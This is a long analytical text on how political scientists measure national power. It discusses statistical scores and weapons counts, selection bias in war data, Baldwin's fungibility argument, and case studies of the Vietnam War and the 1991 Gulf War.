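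The score cannot explain the dispute outcomes on which Carroll and Kenkel trained it. Because it is a forecast of victory based on those outcomes, countries with high scores are bound to have won more of the disputes. That pattern is therefore not evidence that power causes victory. Testing the score on disputes held back from training would show whether its forecasts are accurate, but not why. If countries that use a lot of energy also tend to have better generals, the models will learn to favour high energy use, and the effect of good generals will be counted as power. The score is safer to use for studying other things, such as which countries form alliances.

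The Dispute Outcome Expectations score is partly relational, since it describes a pair of countries and can differ for each opponent. But unlike Dahl's measure, it doesn't subtract the chance that the opponent would act the same way anyway. A country could have a 90 percent chance of winning a dispute over something its opponent was about to give up.

### Counting weapons

In *Material military power* (2023), Mark Souva proposed a more direct measure, which mostly counts the weapons a state already has. He argued that the common measures give implausible results because they focus on latent power, such as population and industry, which a state might later turn into military strength. His measure covers 1865 to 2019 and includes major naval, air and land weapons, as well as nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

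Souva tested the measure on bilateral wars, which have one state on each side. The state with the higher score won about 80 percent of them, compared with 75 percent for military spending and 69 percent for net resources. These gaps are uncertain because there have been so few such wars. If the test included 60, for example, 80 percent would be 48 wars and 75 percent would be 45. The lead over military spending would be only three wars, and a different judgment about who won two of them could nearly remove it. The lead over net resources would be about seven wars, which is harder to dismiss.

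The results also complicate Beckley's argument, since net resources did worse than military spending, which is a gross measure. In 1990, for example, net resources rank Kuwait above Iraq. Kuwait was rich for its size, but it had fewer than 20,000 troops, while Iraq had around a million and thousands of tanks. Iraq invaded that August and took the country in about two days. Kuwait might have used its wealth to build a formidable army over ten years, but it could not build one in time to stop the invasion. Its high income also came mostly from oil, so it was a poor sign of how efficiently Kuwait could use an army.

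Weapons probably did best because they are closest to what the test measures. States make an opponent stop fighting largely by destroying its forces or threatening to, and weapons do this directly. Money adds to a state's forces only after the state spends it on factories, recruitment and training. In a long war states have time to do this, so a count of weapons on the first day becomes less useful. In 1941 Japan had more aircraft carriers than the United States had in the Pacific, but over the next four years American shipyards built more than Japan could match.

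An earlier study, *Research Data: Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states. All three contributed, but it also favoured military capability, which was the strongest and most consistent predictor. The finding that democracies tend to win depended on whether Israel was counted as a Western democracy. Small differences between resource measures call for similar caution, since reclassifying one country can change a result.

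Part of the trouble is that the raw figures are uncertain, because governments hide military spending and sources disagree about it. *Measuring Arms* (Barnum, Fariss and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Global Military Spending Dataset, which combines figures from many existing sources. It uses a latent variable model, which treats each published figure as an imperfect reading of a true amount that nobody can observe directly. The estimate is fairly precise when several sources agree, but when they differ widely, the range of likely values may be too wide to show which of two countries spent more. Better spending data will help with close cases, but it won't make a large budget useful for a task that money cannot achieve.

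### Wars that governments avoid

Another problem with all these tests is that governments choose which wars to fight, so a list of wars is not a random sample of quarrels. When one side is plainly stronger, the weaker side often gives way, and no war appears in the data.

Tests that use only wars can understate how well resources predict who prevails, because they omit disputes in which the weaker state concedes without fighting. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes between a strong state and various weaker ones, the weaker state concedes at once in 70. The other 30 lead to war because the weaker state has some advantage that the resource measure misses, such as mountains or a population willing to suffer heavy losses. The strong state wins 18 of these wars. A researcher with only the war data would report that resources predicted the winner 60 percent of the time, but the strong state got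 its way in 88 of the 100 disputes, including the 70 missing from the data, where its strength mattered most.

In September 1938 Germany gained the Sudetenland without a war, after Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to give it up. This was among the largest gains any state made by threatening force in that decade, but tests that use only wars leave it out. The list of disputes includes threats, so it covers such cases better. It still omits concessions that governments make before anyone threatens them, the problem of anticipated reactions that Friedrich described.

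Selection can also make a resource measure look too good. Suppose a state has more weapons than any of its ten neighbours but could defeat only four of them, because the other six have good natural defences. If its leaders know this, they will attack only those four. The better-armed state will have won every war in the data, and a researcher might conclude that having more weapons nearly guarantees victory, even though it would have been enough against only four of the ten neighbours. Success rates alone don't show which of these two distortions is larger.

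The same difficulty affects Carroll and Kenkel's score. They trained it on pairs of countries that had disputes, but researchers often want to apply it to pairs that never did, which may differ in ways that the six indicators miss. For example, a forecast of how a dispute between Belgium and Bolivia would end would be based on almost no comparable cases.

### Coalitions and the meaning of victory

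Coalitions also make it harder to count winners. France fell in 1940 but was on the winning side in 1945, so a researcher could record it as having lost, won, or lost one war and won another. Souva avoided such decisions by testing only bilateral wars, but this leaves out the world wars, in which states used more resources than in any others.

Researchers who keep coalitions in the data have to combine their members' scores. Weapons and military spending can simply be added up, but with Beckley's proxy the result depends on the method. Suppose a rich state has an output of 100 and a population of 10, which gives it a score of 1,000. Its poor ally has the same output but a population of 100, and scores 100. Adding the scores gives 1,100. But if the researcher treats the coalition as one large country, with an output of 200 and a population of 110, it scores only 364, nearly two thirds less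 than the rich state alone.

Researchers can also disagree about who won. In the Korean War, the US-led coalition saved South Korea but failed in its later attempt to unify the country. Many tests would call the war a draw and leave it out, which makes the data tidier but discards the difference between these two outcomes. Baldwin's concept of scope is useful here, because a state can be strong enough to defend an ally but too weak to conquer the ally's neighbour.

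The success rates are therefore evidence about who wins fights, not about power in general. States with more weapons and money usually beat states with less, with some exceptions such as Vietnam. Souva's measure is a reasonable first estimate of who would win a war between two neighbours, but a diplomat trying to win a vote at the United Nations would have little reason to trust it, since nobody has tested it on votes. It might even mislead the diplomat, if a large arsenal makes smaller countries more determined to vote against its owner.

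### Estimating influence from who follows whom

Minhas and Hoff (2025), in *Decomposing Network Influence*, tried to measure influence by looking at how states respond to each other's conflicts, rather than by counting resources. If Britain tends to turn hostile towards a country soon after the United States does, this may be a sign that the United States influences Britain.

Minhas and Hoff took their data from the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports. For instance, the software recorded a report that President Clinton had imposed sanctions on the Taliban as an action by the United States against Afghanistan. Minhas and Hoff used monthly counts of hostile acts between countries, such as armed attacks and destruction of property, from 2005 to 2012.

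They call their method social influence regression. It predicts how many hostile acts country *i* will direct at country *j* this month from what all countries did to each other last month:

μ(i, j) = Σ a(i, i′) × b(j, j′) × x(i′, j′)

Here x(i′, j′) is based on the number of hostile acts that country i′ directed at country j′ last month. The weight a(i, i′) measures how well the actions of i′ predict those of i, and b(j, j′) measures how well hostility towards j′ predicts hostility towards j. The sum runs over all pairs of countries, and μ is the logarithm of the expected number of acts. The full model also adds direct effects, such as the distance between i and j and whether both are democracies.

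To take an invented example, suppose the United States carried out 19 hostile acts against Iran in May. The model adds one to this count and takes the logarithm, which gives about 3. If the two weights multiply to 0.1, this adds 0.3 to μ for Britain and Iran in June, so the expected number of British acts against Iran rises by about 35 percent.

Minhas and Hoff made the weight for each pair of countries depend on four facts about the pair, rather than estimating each weight separately. These facts are how far apart the countries are, whether they are allies, how much they trade, and how often they make friendly statements. Researchers can therefore use the model to see what goes along with influence as well as where it seems to exist.

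Countries tended to become more hostile to states that their allies had been fighting the month before. They also tended to follow countries into conflict if the two exchanged friendly statements, but were somewhat less likely to follow their trading partners. Neighbours tended to be targets of the same countries.

In months that Minhas and Hoff had held back for testing, the model also predicted hostile acts better than an ordinary regression with similar variables and better than boosted decision trees, a common machine-learning method. This suggests that countries' conflicts depend on one another, and that analyzing each pair of countries in isolation misses this dependence.

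A model can predict conflicts well without showing that one country influenced another. Suppose a country tests a missile in March, the United States imposes sanctions that month, and Britain imposes them in April. The model would count this towards American influence over Britain, even if both governments were reacting to the missile and Britain's parliament was slower. The method meets Dahl's condition that A acts before B, but it can't establish his other condition, that the two actions are connected. It also measures only influence over whom a country fights, and Britain might follow the United States into conflict but ignore it on taxes.

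The weights create a further difficulty. Distance and alliance are the same in both directions, so they add exactly as much to Britain's estimated influence over the United States as to American influence over Britain. The four facts reflect size, wealth and weapons only so far as these affect trade. But more trade lowers the estimate, so a large economy that trades heavily with an ally will appear to have less influence over it than a small economy that trades little, if the two are otherwise alike.

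## The United States in Vietnam and the paradox of unrealized power

When the first American combat troops landed in South Vietnam in March 1965, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops. North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001) measures such gaps by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halving the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. When the allies that sent combat troops are included, the ratio is 53 to 1 in favour of the United States.

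The United States was about ten times North Vietnam's size on both figures, so multiplying them makes the gap look larger than either does alone. But they leave out most of the American advantage, which lay in wealth, industry, aircraft and nuclear weapons. North Vietnam made few weapons and relied on the Soviet Union and China for the rest. Almost any resource measure would have put the United States far ahead.

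The American government wanted a viable, independent and non-communist South Vietnam. It signed a peace agreement in January 1973 and withdrew its last troops that March. North Vietnamese forces captured Saigon, the South's capital, two years later. Sending more soldiers had not brought more control. Andrew Mack points out in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that France had ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of only 15,000. After the Vietnamese took up arms in 1946, France sent nearly 200,000 men and lost, and the United States later did no better with half a million.

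### Five tasks in one war

No single policy-contingency framework fits Vietnam, because the American government was trying to do several things at once. An analyst using the Sprouts' method lists these tasks and identifies whose behaviour had to change for each before asking which resources could have changed it.

| Task | Whose behaviour mattered | Resources that helped | Resources that were useless or did harm | Result |
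|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deter a nuclear attack on the United States | Soviet and Chinese leaders | Nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines | Infantry and helicopters in Vietnam (useless) | No attack, though perhaps none would have come anyway |
| Destroy enemy units in the field | Communist commanders, who could accept or avoid battle | Artillery, aircraft, helicopters, trained infantry | Nuclear weapons (useless) | Heavy enemy losses in large battles, which the commanders then avoided |
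| Stop men and supplies from reaching the South | North Vietnamese troops and drivers | Aircraft, which slowed the traffic | Bombs on the North's few factories (nearly useless) | The traffic grew |
| Make Hanoi give up the South | North Vietnam's leaders | Bombing, as a bargaining tool in 1972 | Earlier bombing, which stiffened resistance (harmful) | An agreement that left Northern troops in the South |
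| Win the loyalty of villagers | Rural South Vietnamese | Small units that stayed to protect villages | Artillery and air strikes near homes (harmful) | Local successes only |

The American arsenal was best suited to deterrence, but deterrence also worked against the United States. According to Arreguín-Toft, American leaders limited the war because they feared that more force would bring in China and start a third world war. China therefore influenced American strategy without having to fight the US Army, an example of what Friedrich called anticipated reactions.

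American forces were also very good at destroying large units. Hanoi's leaders studied early battles, such as Ia Drang in late 1965, and concluded that their regular units would nearly always lose unless they greatly outnumbered the Americans. They told their troops to get so close that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men. They also put more effort into the guerrilla war in the South, where the communist Vietcong insurgents avoided open battle. These tactics left American forces with as much firepower as before but fewer targets.

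Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, relied partly on statistics to run the war. Kitchen cites the Pentagon's use of body counts and kill ratios as an example of measurement distorting decisions. A body count is a reasonable measure of success in destroying units but a poor measure of villagers' loyalty. It can rise while that loyalty falls, for example if soldiers shell a village and count the dead as guerrillas.

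To stop infiltration, American aircraft bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of paths and roads through Laos and Cambodia. By American estimates, the number of soldiers going south each year still rose from about 35,000 in 1965 to about 90,000 in 1967. The insurgents chose when to fight and got most of their food in the South, so they could manage with few outside supplies, and bombing that would have crippled an army of tanks did them much less harm.

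Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to late 1968, was meant to hurt the country enough to make its leaders stop supporting the insurgency. McNamara's own reports eventually put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. The historian Stanley Karnow, whom Arreguín-Toft quotes, found that the raids revived nationalist feeling and led people who may have disliked communist rule to join the resistance. If so, the bombing gave the United States negative power over Hanoi, in Dahl's sense. Heavy bombing in December 1972 may have helped to get the peace agreement signed the next month, but the agreement did not require Hanoi to give up the South, and it allowed Hanoi's troops to stay there.

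In the villages, both firepower and money could do harm. Artillery and air strikes killed civilians and turned possible allies against the government. The Strategic Hamlet Program, which began in 1962, moved villagers into fortified settlements. Corrupt officials often stole the funds and failed to deliver the promised weapons, and many of the displaced villagers went over to the Vietcong. The US Marines had more success with combined action platoons, in which small groups of marines worked with village militias and patrolled in widening circles. These platoons needed little equipment but a lot of time. Their success also showed villagers that Saigon could not protect them alone.

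### Two explanations of failure

The war was one of Baldwin's examples of the paradox of unrealized power. People asked how the greatest power in the world could lose to "night-riders in black pajamas", as the historian Arthur Schlesinger put it. The usual explanation is faulty conversion, meaning that the United States had the power but lacked the skill, organization or will to use it, like a card player who plays a good hand badly.

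Baldwin preferred to blame the analyst, who has counted resources that are useful for one purpose and expected them to be just as useful for another. In his version, the player "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". The paradox disappears because a country can be strong in one situation and weak in another.

He first asks what makes something a power resource. Almost anything can influence somebody. A smile may get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Oil and uranium gave nobody power before people had a use for them. An analyst therefore can't tell whether something is a power resource without considering a real or imagined situation in which someone uses it.

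The next step in the argument is that political resources have low fungibility, meaning they are hard to convert from one use to another. Baldwin accepted that fungibility varies. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank high, and two-headed goats and hula hoops to rank low. An oilfield's owner can sell it and buy a factory, but a government that can deter a nuclear attack cannot trade this ability for leadership of the Third World.

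A resource can also become a liability, as American shells did when they fell on Vietnamese villages. Threatening voters with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in an election for mayor of New Haven, and possessing nuclear weapons makes it harder for a country to get one of its citizens elected secretary-general of the United Nations. An analyst who only discounts a resource's value in a new setting will miss such cases, because a discount cannot make the value negative.

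One of Baldwin's two reasons for preferring his explanation is that the conversion explanation can excuse any mistake by the analyst. He imagined someone puzzled that a country with so many two-headed goats and asses' jawbones had lost World War III, who concluded that its leaders must have lacked skill or commitment. The Air Force responded to the failure of Rolling Thunder in a similar way. Its generals and civilian leaders had shared a theory that strategic bombing works. When the campaign failed, the Air Force blamed the choice of targets and the way the campaign was run, and kept the theory. McNamara and others eventually concluded that strategic bombing could not work against North Vietnam.

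His other reason is that the conversion explanation directs attention to the wrong actor. If A threatens to beat B and B still refuses to obey, an analyst who thinks in terms of conversion will look for a flaw in how A made the threat. But if B is a masochist, a more skillful threat would not have helped. Baldwin criticized the political scientist Klaus Knorr for considering B's values only when explaining how A's potential power became actual, because A never had that potential power if B's values made the threat useless.

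Skill and will still matter. Baldwin treated skill as one more resource, and wanted estimates of power to include the chances that an actor would use its other resources competently and be committed enough to succeed. Suppose a campaign has a 60 percent chance of working if a government keeps it up for ten years and no chance if the government stops early, and the government has a 30 percent chance of lasting the ten years. The estimate should be 18 percent. An analyst who forecasts 60 percent and later blames weak leaders should have included the chance of stopping early in the forecast. Skill also has a scope, since a general who is very good with tanks may be bad at village politics.

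Baldwin then turned to the burden of proof. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who published *Power and Interdependence* in 1977, doubted that power was very fungible but still treated failures as exceptions to be explained. Baldwin wanted analysts to assume that a resource works only in particular situations until there is evidence that it works more widely. Anyone who says that aircraft carriers help in trade negotiations would have to show how.

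He proposed the rule as a working assumption partly because he saw many of his colleagues exaggerating fungibility and hardly any exaggerating the importance of context. That was a sensible reason in 1979, but it would no longer apply if scholars came to make the opposite mistake.

### Stating the framework in advance

The mismatch explanation can also excuse any failed forecast. An analyst who expected the United States to win in Vietnam can say afterwards that its resources suited a different kind of war. If analysts explain every unexpected defeat this way, the explanation is no better than blaming the loser's lack of will.

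The remedy is for analysts to write down the framework before they know the result. They would name the actor, the target, the demand, the means, the deadline and the losses the actor will accept, and then give a probability. In early 1965 an analyst might have written that bombing had a 60 percent chance of making Hanoi stop sending troops south by the end of 1967 without a war with China, compared with 10 percent without bombing. At the end of 1967 the analyst could blame bad luck or admit a mistake, but could hardly claim that the bombing had been meant to achieve something else. One failure would prove little, but if only a fifth of many such 60 percent forecasts came true, the analyst would clearly be overrating bombing.

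Some people saw the mismatch in advance. On 1 July 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned President Lyndon Johnson that nobody could promise victory over the Vietcong, or even talks on American terms, no matter how many hundred thousand foreign troops he sent. Ball named the target, the demand and the resource, and was pessimistic about the same tasks that later failed. His warning is better evidence than any explanation written after 1975, but it is only one forecast, and people remember it because it was right.

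Stating a framework in advance also helps to separate poor use from unsuitable resources, which is otherwise difficult if skill counts as a resource. A failure is due to poor use if a competent commander with the same resources and limits would probably have succeeded. In the villages, poor use explains part of the failure. The Marines' platoons did better with little equipment than Army units did with a lot, and honest officials would have made the resettlement programme less disastrous. Poor use is a weaker explanation for the failure to make Hanoi give up the South, because American governments tried gradual bombing, heavy bombing, a ground war and secret diplomacy over eight years, and none of them worked.

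Defenders of the conversion explanation can reply that the United States never invaded the North or used nuclear weapons. Keohane and Nye argued more generally that the state with superior military force will prevail if it can ignore costs. Baldwin objected that force can be counterproductive even then. In Vietnam, limits on force were also part of the task. The United States wanted a viable South Vietnam without a war against China, and McNamara concluded in 1967 that bombing the North to its breaking point would have meant something close to genocide. A government willing to do that would have been attempting a different task. Analysts can disagree about which limits were real and which were timid, but one who lists them before making a forecast cannot change them afterwards to save it.

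Baldwin acknowledged that this precision makes theories of power less simple and prevents anyone from producing a single ranking of states. He hoped for "middle-level" theories, which would cover a type of situation rather than all of world politics or a single event. It is hard to decide how narrow such a theory should be. If a researcher sorts 200 wars by four tasks, three kinds of terrain and two levels of foreign support, the 24 groups will average about eight wars each, too few to show much. A framework as narrow as "fighting guerrillas in the Vietnamese highlands after 1965" covers only one case, so its predictions can't be tested on any others.

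Planners also have to buy weapons before they know which task they will face. Baldwin argued that governments cannot save up power for emergencies as a household saves money, so preparing for the worst may leave them less able to deal with something milder and more likely. The US Army had trained and equipped itself for a land war in Europe, and Arreguín-Toft notes that such forces, equipment and training are not fungible. Preparing for Europe may still have been sensible, because losing a war there would have been much worse for the United States than losing one in Vietnam.

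### The dispute over the fungibility of force

Robert Art, a political scientist at Brandeis University, made the opposite case in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). He argued that military power affects non-military matters through spillover and linkage. Spillover occurs when a military result changes economic or political relations. For example, American protection during the Cold War made it easier for Western European countries to open their economies to one another, because they had less reason to fear each other's gains. Linkage occurs when a state deliberately ties its military help to a concession on something else.

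Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered him in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). Baldwin had never said that force was useful for only one thing, and Art did not think it was as fungible as money, so they disagreed mainly about what an analyst should assume when there is no evidence about a particular use of force.

Art also thought that force is more fungible for strong states, which can do more things with it. Baldwin replied in a later handbook chapter that rich people can buy more than poor people because they have more money, not because each dollar is more fungible. For forecasting, this means that a state with a huge arsenal may well succeed at more tasks than a state with a small one, but adding to the arsenal won't necessarily help with the next task.

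American dealings over the dollar in the 1960s offer some support to both men. The United States had promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold and feared they would ask for too much. In March 1967 the president of West Germany's central bank assured the Americans in writing that it would not convert its dollars. He did so during negotiations over the cost of keeping American troops in the country, so this looks like the linkage Art described. France also benefited from American protection, but under Charles de Gaulle it bought large amounts of American gold, and in 1966 it withdrew from NATO's military command. American protection gave Washington influence over West Germany's monetary policy but very little over France's, because the West German government was much more worried about losing that protection.

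Drezner (2019), in *Power*, suggests that how easily a government can convert resources into influence depends partly on time. In a crisis it has to use what it already has, so conversion is hard. Over decades it can turn wealth into weapons or use attractive ideas to change what other countries want. This helps to reconcile Baldwin and Art, since Baldwin's *Pueblo* example lasted months and Art's Cold War example decades. Vietnam shows that time is not enough. The American war lasted eight years, long enough to train a new army, but most of the US military never adapted to fighting guerrillas.

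### Unequal stakes

In the most common version of the conversion explanation, the United States lost because it lacked the will to win. Mack accepted that American will gave out, but argued that the relationship between the two sides made this likely from the start. Because North Vietnam could not invade the United States, while American forces were already in Vietnam, the war was total for North Vietnam but limited for the United States.

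This affected how much of its strength each side could use. At the peak in 1968, about a quarter of one percent of the American population was serving in Vietnam. The United States had the people and factories to send many more troops, but a government can't easily mobilize a whole country against an enemy that poses no direct threat to it. For the same reason, the war had to compete with other goals, such as welfare spending and low taxes. Few Britons protested when their air force burned German cities in the Second World War, but many Americans protested against the bombing of Vietnam in the 1960s. Mack attributed the difference to what people believed was at stake, not to how much they cared about suffering.

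The insurgents could win without defeating the American army if they survived and kept inflicting losses until political support for the war collapsed in the United States. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969, shortly before joining the government, that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." American commanders left their troops open to attack when they spread them out to control territory, and left other places unguarded when they concentrated them. Sending enough men to do both would have increased opposition at home.

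In the Tet Offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked towns and bases across the South. They suffered terrible losses but won a political victory. The offensive shocked an American public that had been expecting success, Johnson decided not to run for re-election, and his government for the first time refused the military's request for more men, about 200,000. Similarly, France gave up its war in Indochina after losing the base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, even though the base held only 3 percent of its forces in the region.

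Mack's argument improves on Cline's single score for national will because it gives a reason to expect less will in some wars than in others. An analyst could have applied it in 1965 without knowing the result. It also fits Baldwin's advice to include commitment in the estimate.

The argument does not easily explain some other cases. The Soviet Union was in no danger of invasion from Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, but it crushed resistance in both. Mack answered that Soviet leaders saw a large interest in keeping their allies in line, and won before opposition could build up. This is reasonable, but it means an analyst has to judge the stakes in each case and can't infer them from the gap in power. Mack did not think any one model would cover every such war.

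### Opposed strategies

Arreguín-Toft disputed the idea that strong states have less at stake in wars against weak ones. Strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 partly because it believed that the safety of the route to India depended on the result. American leaders came to believe that their credibility depended on South Vietnam. Both states cared far more about the outcome than their power would suggest. He also found that weak sides had won increasingly often over time, which the stakes explanation does not account for if the gap in power stays the same.

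Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome of a war between unequal sides depends on how their strategies interact. A direct approach attacks the enemy's ability to fight, usually by destroying its forces. An indirect approach attacks its will. The weak side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the strong side through what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or continuing to bomb them with no military result. If both sides use the same approach, the weak side has no protection from the other's greater strength. If they use opposite approaches, the weak side can avoid or outlast that strength, and the delay wears down support for the war in the stronger country.

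To test this, Arreguín-Toft listed 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which the stronger side's population multiplied by the size of its armed forces was at least ten times the weaker side's figure. The weak side won nearly 30 percent of them. The strong side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7, and their share of the wars rose from 6 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950.

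The 63 percent is less secure than it looks, because it comes from 14 of only 22 wars. The classification of the wars is also questionable. Arreguín-Toft says that he counted Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but his list of cases puts it among the wars in which both sides used the same approach. Moving it would barely change the percentages. But the list also puts the French war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan in the same-approach group, where the theory predicts that the strong side will win. Two of the century's best-known guerrilla victories therefore count against the theory, even though they seem to be the kind of war it was meant to explain.

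More seriously, he classified the strategies after the wars were over, and when strategies changed during a war, he used the last combination. He counts the Boer War as a same-approach victory for Britain because the British ended it by putting civilians in concentration camps, after the Boers' guerrilla methods had worked for a long time. An analyst in 1900 could not have known which combination would be the last. The theory is a useful warning about using firepower against guerrillas, but this test does not show how well it predicts outcomes.

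Arreguín-Toft divides the Vietnam War into four contests, much as the policy-contingency method does. In his judgment, the United States lost the bombing campaign and the early fight against the guerrillas but won the battles between regular units. He also counts the Phoenix Program, which targeted the Vietcong's leaders and organization in the villages, as an American win. A North Vietnamese foreign minister later admitted that Phoenix had destroyed many bases. But the program's killings also made it harder to win the loyalty of the people living around the Vietcong's network.

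His results also support resource measures. The strong side won about 70 percent of these very unequal wars, and he concludes that material power alone explains most of the outcomes. An analyst who knew only the relative size of the two countries would have had good reason to expect the United States to win, but with less confidence than a ratio of 53 to 1 might suggest.

### Whether North Vietnam was the stronger power

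Beckley, who prefers to measure net resources, objects that judging power by outcomes would make North Vietnam more powerful than the United States. He considers this absurd, and it is absurd as a claim about the two countries' overall power. Kitchen makes a similar point in discussing the exercise fallacy.

On the relational view, North Vietnam was stronger than the United States on one matter, who would govern the South. This claim seems implausible only if that limit is left out. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, because Hanoi held out for eight years against several different American strategies.

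Hanoi's ability to resist the United States was different from its power over Washington. The United States could have failed to change Hanoi's policy and still kept half a million troops in the South for another twenty years. But by making the war expensive, with no end in sight, Hanoi helped bring about an American withdrawal that would otherwise have come later or not at all. American voters and politicians also had a large part in that decision.

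Hanoi got very little else from the United States. The American government vetoed Vietnam's applications to join the United Nations in 1975 and 1976 and kept a trade embargo on the country until 1994. In February 1973, President Richard Nixon wrote to North Vietnam's prime minister about $3.25 billion in grants for reconstruction. Vietnam's leaders asked for the money for years after the war but never received it.

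## The 1991 Gulf War and the effect of how forces are used

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States assembled a coalition to make it leave. The United Nations gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to withdraw. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, ignored the deadline, so the threat of force failed. The coalition then bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, began a ground attack on 24 February and drove them out of Kuwait within four days.

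Iraq's army was one of the largest in the world and had recently fought Iran for eight years. It had 43 divisions in and around Kuwait, with thousands of tanks. Almost any resource measure would still have favoured the coalition, which had 795,000 troops and far more money and aircraft. Analysts generally expected the coalition to win and disagreed mainly about how many of its soldiers would die.

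About 240 coalition troops died, or one in every 3,300. Stephen Biddle wrote in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the best published forecast of losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. The coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which people had regarded as a model of one-sided victory.

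The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the rate counts every soldier in the theatre, and modern armies have more mechanics, clerks and drivers than older ones. But individual battles were just as one-sided. American resources had achieved less in Vietnam than one would expect from counting them, whereas in 1991 they achieved the expected result with far fewer losses than any model had predicted.

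### Explanations from numbers, weapons and skill

Biddle later sorted theories of victory into three groups, which the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarizes. Some theories explain victory by the size of an army, population or economy, others by technology, and the rest by force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. Analysts used all three kinds of theory to explain the Gulf War.

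Superior numbers poorly explain the details of the coalition's success. It had more troops overall, but it did not outnumber the Iraqis locally in some of the main battles. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of about the same size that was waiting in prepared positions. Armies usually consider this a bad ratio for the attacker, but the Americans destroyed the Iraqi brigade's armour in 40 minutes without losing a soldier.

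Air power weakened the Iraqi army but left a large force that fought the ground troops, contrary to a popular explanation that bombing had already won the war. Bombing destroyed about 48 percent of the Iraqi tanks in the area, and many conscripts near the border surrendered at once. But about 2,000 tanks survived, and the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost less than a quarter of theirs. Some Guard infantry hid until American vehicles had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. Biddle estimates that at least 600 Iraqi tanks actively resisted, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

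Others credited the US Army's M1A1 tank. Its thermal sights detect heat through darkness and dust, and its shells could destroy an Iraqi tank from three kilometres away. But the two US Marine divisions mostly used M60s, an older tank without these sights or shells, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with M1A1s nearly always lose mock battles against a resident force playing an enemy with Soviet T-72s, the Guard's main tank. The resident force fights on the same ground all year and makes few mistakes.

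Skill alone doesn't explain the coalition's low losses either. American crews were much better than Iraqi ones, but the Israelis in 1967 and the British in North Africa in 1941 were also much better than their opponents, and they had loss rates at least ten times higher than the coalition's. Biddle concluded that skill and technology had multiplied each other's effects. The coalition's new weapons let skilled troops punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than earlier armies could have.

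### How troops survive modern firepower

Biddle turned this argument into a general theory of land warfare in *Military Power* (2004). The theory begins with the firepower that armies had acquired by 1914, when machine guns and quick-firing artillery could kill almost anyone who moved in the open. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties, many of them men who had walked towards the German trenches in lines.

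The number of soldiers a shell kills depends on how far apart they are. A shell that kills everyone within 15 metres covers about 700 square metres. It kills about 70 soldiers if they stand one to every 10 square metres, but usually one or none if they spread out to one per 1,000 square metres.

By 1918 European armies had worked out how to move and fight under such fire, and Biddle calls their methods the modern system. Its main elements are:

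- **Cover**, which is anything that stops bullets and fragments, such as a ditch or a dugout.
- **Concealment**, which hides troops but may not protect them, as a hedge does.
- **Dispersion**, or spreading out so that one shell cannot kill many people.
- **Suppression**, or firing at the enemy so that they keep their heads down while other troops move. It can work even if it hits nobody.
- **Combined arms**, or using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Infantry can clear anti-tank crews out of a wood that tanks cannot enter, and tanks can destroy a machine gun that has trapped the infantry.

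Attackers who use the modern system advance in small groups. Each group picks its own route from one piece of cover to the next, while other troops and artillery suppress the defenders. Commanders mass their forces at a few points and accept the risk of being weak elsewhere.

Defenders dig in, hide and spread their positions over many kilometres from front to back. They keep a large reserve to block or counterattack the enemy's main effort. Attackers who get through the first positions are then tired and beyond the range of much of their own artillery when they meet fresh troops.

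All this is difficult. Scattered groups can't wait for a colonel's orders, so sergeants and lieutenants have to make decisions. Owens (2006), in *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, notes that an autocratic state may be unwilling to give junior officers that much freedom. Defending in depth also means giving up some ground at first, which is hard for a government to accept when its citizens live there.

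The theory implies that the value of a weapon depends on what the enemy does. Better sights and longer range do great damage to troops in the open but much less to troops hidden below ground. Extra soldiers are also worth less to an army that exposes itself, because they may die before they can fight. Better weapons should therefore widen the gap between armies that use the modern system and armies that don't. When both sides use it, Biddle expects new weapons to change the results much less.

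### The variables of the model

Biddle also wrote the theory as a mathematical model. It uses the size of each side's forces and the length of the front to represent numbers, and the average year in which each side's weapons were introduced to represent technology. The other inputs describe force employment. For the attacker, these are mainly the speed of the advance and the width of the assault. For the defender, they are the depth of the position, the share of troops in reserve, the share of forward troops who are exposed, and how fast reserves can move. The model estimates how much ground the attacker gains, how long the fighting lasts and how many casualties each side suffers.

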